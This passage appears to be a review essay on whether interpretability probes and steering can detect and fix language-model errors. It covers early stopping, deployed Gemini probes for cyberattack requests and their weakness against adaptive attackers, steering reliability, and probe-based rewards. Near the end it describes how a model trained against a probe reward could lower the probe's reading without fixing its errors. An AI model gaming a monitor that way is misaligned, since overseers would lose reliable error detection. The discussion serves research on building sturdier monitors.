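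Confidence and effort are process states, but they behave more like facts than like correctness, as the rival explanation predicts. That explanation also predicts Roy and colleagues' failure to correct factual answers without supplying the right ones. Repairs to reasoning also seem to depend on the particular mistake. Goel and colleagues found that regenerating a faulty earlier step helped most when the step used the wrong unit, but did more harm than good when it took a percentage of the wrong amount.

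There is separate evidence that a state can be equally readable at several layers but easier to edit at some of them. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) steered a 7B Qwen model's decisions about using tools. Probes detected errors about equally well between layers 16 and 22, with an AUROC near 0.96, but the number of decisions corrected minus the number spoiled rose from 13 at layer 16 to 46 at layer 20. Stronger edits may explain part of the increase, because the steering vectors were several times longer in the later layers.

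The hardest result for the rival explanation to account for comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify patients who needed urgent attention. The desired output was known, and there were only two options. A probe on a 7B Qwen model separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model itself missed 79 of 144 urgent cases. The best steering method corrected only 19 of these and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder had no effect.

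Several details make this result less damaging than it looks. The probe read an average over all the prompt's tokens, but the steering edited only the last token at each step. The steering direction ran from missed urgent cases to detected ones, and its cosine with the direction that separated urgent from harmless cases was only 0.50. The probe may also have relied partly on the source of the cases. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that only distinguished these two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the second and third conditions held, but it shows that a known answer and a good probe don't guarantee a successful edit.

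This defence reveals a weakness in the rival explanation. If researchers decide whether later layers read a state by checking whether edits to it work, no result could count against the explanation. They would have to measure whether later layers read the state separately, for example by patching the state in one set of runs before testing a steering direction in another. The table has the same problem, since the results were known before anyone filled in the conditions.

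### The best reply for a difference in kind

Someone who thinks facts and process states differ in kind can accept most of the table and argue that its last row supports their view. "In Paris" means the same thing for every landmark, so an editor can specify it in advance, but "correct" describes how an answer relates to a particular problem, so it has no fixed content to specify. No vector could contain the correct answer to every problem. On this view, the answer is missing because of what an error signal is, not because of how researchers designed their experiments.

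They could add that the editor knows the error signal should be low, but that lowering it doesn't undo the mistake, because the signal comes after the mistake. A fact is different because the model retrieves it before answering, so changing the fact changes the answer.

Nwadike and colleagues also point out that other researchers have raised accuracy by steering how much a model reflects or switches between approaches. They argue that if such changes lead to correct answers, a search for a direction that produces correct answers should find them, yet their own search found nothing useful. This argument is less convincing than it sounds because their search kept the model's earlier moves fixed, so it couldn't reward the model for searching better.

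The reply is a strong defence of a narrower claim. It separates assessments of an answer from representations of its content, which is not the same as separating process states from facts. Effort, for instance, is neither an assessment of an answer nor a representation of its content. The reply also does not settle whether an error signal is only a readout. Yuan and colleagues subtracted the error direction, which should make the model act as if nothing were wrong. Raising the signal would be a better way to make it look for a mistake.

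### An experiment that would separate the accounts

An experiment could give a fact edit and an error edit the same amount of information. A model would answer multiple-choice questions about facts with 2, 4 or 16 options, using a single token, and then answer each question again. Between the two answers, the researchers would make one of these changes:

- **Error edit.** They raise the error signal after the model's first answer, for instance at the line break where Gemma assesses its answers.
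- **Fact edit without an answer.** They weaken the association between the subject and the first answer but put nothing in its place.
- **Fact edit with an answer.** They steer the subject's hidden state towards the right option.
- **Statement in the prompt.** They leave the hidden states alone and add a sentence saying that the first answer was wrong.

A fair comparison would require computing all the directions as mean differences, matching their side effects on neutral text, and including random directions. The error edit, the fact edit without an answer and the statement all convey only that the first answer was wrong. With no other information, a model guessing at random among the remaining options would be right 100% of the time with 2 options, 33% with 4 and 7% with 16.

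If the rival explanation is right, the error edit should correct most wrong answers when there are two options, and fewer as the number of options grows. The fact edit that doesn't include an answer should decline in the same way, while the one that does should keep working. With two options, raising the error signal after a right answer should also make the model switch to the wrong one.

If error signals are only readouts, the error edit should do no better than a random direction even with two options, although the statement in the prompt works. For this to count as evidence, the researchers would also have to ask the model whether its first answer was right. If the edit changed the verdict to "wrong" but the model still repeated its answer, the result would strongly support Yuan and colleagues. If neither the verdict nor the answer changed, the edit probably missed the signal.

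The researchers could then let the model reason before its second answer. With 16 options, a single bit rules out very little. So if the model reasons in both cases and the error edit still helps much more than an edit in a random direction, the extra gain would have to come from a search that the error edit started.

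## What can each kind of representation be used for in controlling a model?

An error signal can be useful even if editing it doesn't fix the error. A developer can read the signal with a probe to decide whether the model should stop, try again, decline to answer or pass the problem to a person. These uses only require the signal to predict the outcome. Other kinds of control, such as making a model more truthful or more concise, require changing the model itself.

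### Stopping when the answer is probably right

Reasoning models often find the right answer and then keep checking it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe to stop the models sooner. They divided chains of thought into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, and trained a small probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk to predict whether that answer was right. On a new problem, they took the first answer whose predicted probability of being right exceeded a threshold.

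With an 8B distilled DeepSeek model on the MATH test, a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without lowering accuracy. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when the researchers stopped every trace after the same number of chunks and used a similar total number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues can be criticized for discarding problems that the model had not finished after 30,000 tokens, because a stopping rule matters most for runaway reasoning. For this model, 491 of the 500 test problems remained, with traces averaging about 4,200 tokens. If the nine missing traces had each used 30,000 tokens and the probe had never stopped them, the saving would have been about 21% instead of 24%. The exclusion matters more on harder problems. For the 32B model, only 25 of 30 AIME competition problems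 remained.

The last layer is a sensible place to read the signal but a poor place to edit it because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the model has by then already done the computation that produced it.

A broader test gave much worse results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, stored full reasoning traces from five models and replayed them to different stopping methods, so that every method saw the same text. Two of the methods, TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration, use trained predictors that read hidden states. The researchers retrained both on competition mathematics. EntroCut, which needs no training, uses the uncertainty in the model's output. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics and science:

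| Model | No reasoning | TERMINATOR | Thought Calibration | EntroCut | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 49.3% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% | 45.0% | 66.1% | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 46.9% | 57.2% | 30.8% | 70.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.3% | 63.3% | 51.9% | 74.1% | 82.1% |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 29.7% | 28.6% | 55.3% | 70.9% | 74.9% |

The two hidden-state methods lost between 10 and 49 percentage points compared with full reasoning. On the 4B Qwen model, Thought Calibration did worse than no reasoning. No method was best everywhere. Forced stops sometimes also failed because the model kept reasoning in its final answer.

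This may be partly because a stopping threshold depends on calibration, which transfers less well than ranking. When Zhang and colleagues applied their MATH probe to AIME problems, its AUROC was 0.76, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME. But its calibration error rose from 0.03 on MATH to 0.28 on AIME, so a score of 0.85 no longer meant an 85% chance of being right.

Stopping when the model's provisional answer no longer changes can also fail, because the answer may settle before the reasoning is finished. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that gave the placeholder answer 0 the first 27 times the researchers asked, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that signals based on provisional answers often trigger a stop while the model is still correcting itself.

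*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probes consistently did better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length, including on datasets they were not trained on. This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about when a particular trace can be stopped. But beating a fixed cutoff is a lower standard than matching full reasoning, which is what a developer who can't accept a loss of accuracy would need.

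### Choosing what to do after a warning

A warning can lead to several actions. Sadeghi and Becker used one to decide when to steer a model towards abstention, and Dong and colleagues used one to decide when to steer neurons linked to correct reasoning. A developer could also retry the problem or send it to a stronger model. The right action depends on why the model failed.

Subhnil and colleagues, whose correctness probe missed most of the failures that a retry wouldn't fix, built another classifier that uses sparse features of the MLP blocks' activity over a finished wrong solution. It predicts whether the problem was beyond the model from the start or a single step ruined a promising attempt. The developer should ask for help in the first case, while in the second it is worth trying again. The classifier's AUROC was higher than that of the best alternative that doesn't use hidden states,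 but only modestly, by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. It also can't be used until something else has established that the answer is wrong.

Internal signals can also help manage long tasks. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses hidden states just before an agent acts to predict whether it will soon need to compress its history or recall something from it. A separate controller then manages the agent's memory. The paper describes its claims as predictive, not causal, which is enough for managing memory.

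### Do the signals survive a change of data?

A monitor usually has to work on material that differs from its training data. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, studied this problem with two models that wrote programs and then judged them with a single "Yes" or "No". These verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate, with correct and incorrect programs given equal weight. A developer could use a signal that predicted which verdicts were right to decide when to run the slower tests.

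They compared the probability the model gave to its verdict, an ordinary linear probe, and a "value probe" that read only the values along six directions. They chose these directions by editing, using distributed alignment search to find directions along which swapping values between two runs also swapped the verdicts.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a verdict was right. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

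| Model and signal | Same programming language | New language | LiveCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench, used on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.672 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.699 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.569 | 0.598 |
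| gpt-oss-20b, ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
| gpt-oss-20b, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.695 | 0.599 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe's performance dropped much less than the ordinary probe's when the programming language changed. This suggests that directions the model uses can be read more reliably than directions that only correlate with the outcome. The advantage did not appear in gpt-oss, and on BigCodeBench both of Qwen3-Coder's trained probes did slightly worse than guessing.

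Even the better scores overstate how well these signals work for judging a particular program. When Campos and colleagues compared Qwen3-Coder's verdicts on different programs for the same problem in a new language, the trained methods had an AUROC of only about 0.62. As with Yuan and colleagues' error probe, much of the additional performance in the better scores came from identifying problems on which the model was unreliable. Such a signal is therefore most useful for deciding which problems need testing.

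In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the six values produced the intended verdict at least 91% of the time, but a probe on the same values predicted whether verdicts were right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. The values were therefore useful for controlling verdicts but poor for detecting wrong ones, which is the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues claim about error signals.

### Probes in a deployed product

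Google has deployed activation probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes detect a property of the user's request rather than a stored fact or a process state, but monitors for errors would have many of the same difficulties.

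Probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. The best probes performed about as well as a separate Gemini model instructed to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The main weakness was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Suppose that 20 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and all other tokens score 0. A probe that averages these scores gives 2 for a 100-token prompt but 0.02 for a 10,000-token prompt. Probes that weight some tokens more heavily instead raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues reduced these errors with probes that use the highest score of any single token or short stretch of text.

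They also gave false alarms the most weight when setting the threshold, because when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

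Errors are much more common than attacks, so this problem is less severe for them. If a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, a probe that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones raises 160 correct alarms and 160 false ones. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88. Half the alarms are still false, which would be acceptable if each alarm triggered a quick second check, but not if each one caused the answer to be withheld.

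Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a second check of this kind. The probe handles the clear cases, and a language model handles the uncertain ones. Together they missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and the language model was needed for less than 10% of requests. However, the new probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult.

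### How reliable is steering across models?

A failed edit changes the model's behaviour directly, whereas a failed probe gives a bad warning. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Earlier studies had tested them on only a few.

Two of the methods compress examples of a task, such as translation or finding antonyms, into a vector and insert it into a run without examples. The results varied widely, and some model families showed no improvement even after an extensive search for good settings.

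The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of the last layer with those of an earlier one, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually. On a test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. But of the ten models compared, two improved, five stayed the same and three got worse, including Qwen2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found that, in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to tell them apart.

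Steering vectors can also stop working when the prompt changes, according to Braun. A sceptic could conclude that an edit's success in one model and on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of how it will work elsewhere.

Many failures may come from choosing the wrong components to edit, in which case better selection could prevent them. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) chose attention heads by their measured effect. To find heads that control whether a model writes in verse, for example, they ran the model on a request for prose, replaced one head's output with its output from a request for verse, and measured how much this raised the probability of a whole response in verse. They then steered the heads with the largest effects.

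In a 14B Qwen model, mean-difference steering induced refusal with an average success rate of 46% using heads chosen by causal selection, 20% using heads chosen by probes and 25% using random heads. These averages cover many strengths and numbers of heads, so they show how well each method works across settings, not its best result. With another way of steering, probe selection was better than causal selection at producing verse in the same model, by 45% to 20%.

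These results support choosing edits by their effects, but they don't answer the sceptic's main objection. The edits targeted refusal, sycophancy and style, which are neither stored facts nor process states. A developer would also still have to test each edit on the model and prompts in question.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Steering usually adds the same vector at every token, including where it does harm. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the vector to decide which weights to change permanently. For each attention head or MLP neuron with output matrix W, the edit is

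W' = W + λ·v·kᵀ, where k = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

Here v is the steering direction with length one, and λ sets the strength. For an input h, the component's output along v becomes

vᵀW'h = (1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖)·vᵀWh

The edit therefore multiplies what the component already writes along v by a constant. If ‖Wᵀv‖ is 2 and λ is 0.5, the contribution grows by 25%. If the component writes nothing along v for some input, it still writes nothing along v after the edit, whereas ordinary steering adds v whatever the input. ThinkEdit stops selected heads from writing along a direction, which is equivalent to a multiplier of zero.

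The method sets λ using the cosine between v and the component's average output. It strengthens components whose average output points along v, weakens those whose average output points the other way, and leaves those with a small cosine unchanged.

Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest of three steering methods by an average of 17.2% in refusing harmful requests, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening reasoning. These comparisons were made at equal accuracy on other tasks, such as school mathematics and programming questions, so Steer2Edit gives more control for the same side effects but doesn't remove them. One steering method did about equally well at making a Mistral model refuse harmful requests. A permanent edit also applies to every request, so a probe can't switch it on only when needed.

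The edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning involved MLP neurons across many layers. This is relevant to Yuan and colleagues' explanation for why reasoning resists editing. Reasoning length seems to depend on computation across the network, but a coordinated edit could change it.

### Training a model to act on the signal

Yuan and colleagues suggest training models to act on their error signals. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried something similar with factual errors in long answers. Their pipeline for Gemma 3 12B has four steps:

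1. One probe finds claims in the model's answer, and another estimates which of them are false.
2. The model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim, and writes a response.
3. Two further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolves the error.
4. Reinforcement learning uses these estimates as part of the reward, together with checks that the response is readable and on topic.

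A stronger model with web search supplied the labels for the probes, but the probes cost about 90 times less per rewarded response. The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer errors. Another 35 came from putting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same monitor reduced false claims by roughly 31%. Training therefore seems to have helped considerably, although the full system also chose the best of 32 proposed responses each time.

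A reward based on hidden states creates a new risk, because the model may learn to change the probe's reading without correcting the error. In the earlier two-number example, the best probe computes h₁ − 0.9h₂. If training rewards a low score, the model can lower the score by raising the irrelevant h₂ without changing h₁. The probe would then detect fewer errors even though the model made just as many.

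Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could affect its score only through the text it wrote, not by changing its own hidden states. It might still learn wording that misleads the frozen copy. After training, applying the same probes to the trained model's states to help choose among its 32 responses improved the results slightly, so the probes remained informative after this kind of training. This result doesn't show whether they would remain informative if training rewarded the model based on probe readings of its own states.

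Other methods take the reward from the model itself. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes LaSeR, which guides reinforcement learning with a score the model gives itself at the last token, and SWIFT, which reads rewards from hidden states to choose among several answers. Choosing answers with SWIFT doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't learn to fool the probe. With a method like LaSeR, researchers would need to keep checking the score against an outside answer key during training.

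Mathematics would also be a harder test of Yuan and colleagues' suggestion, because retracting a false claim can be enough to correct a biography but is not enough to correct a calculation.
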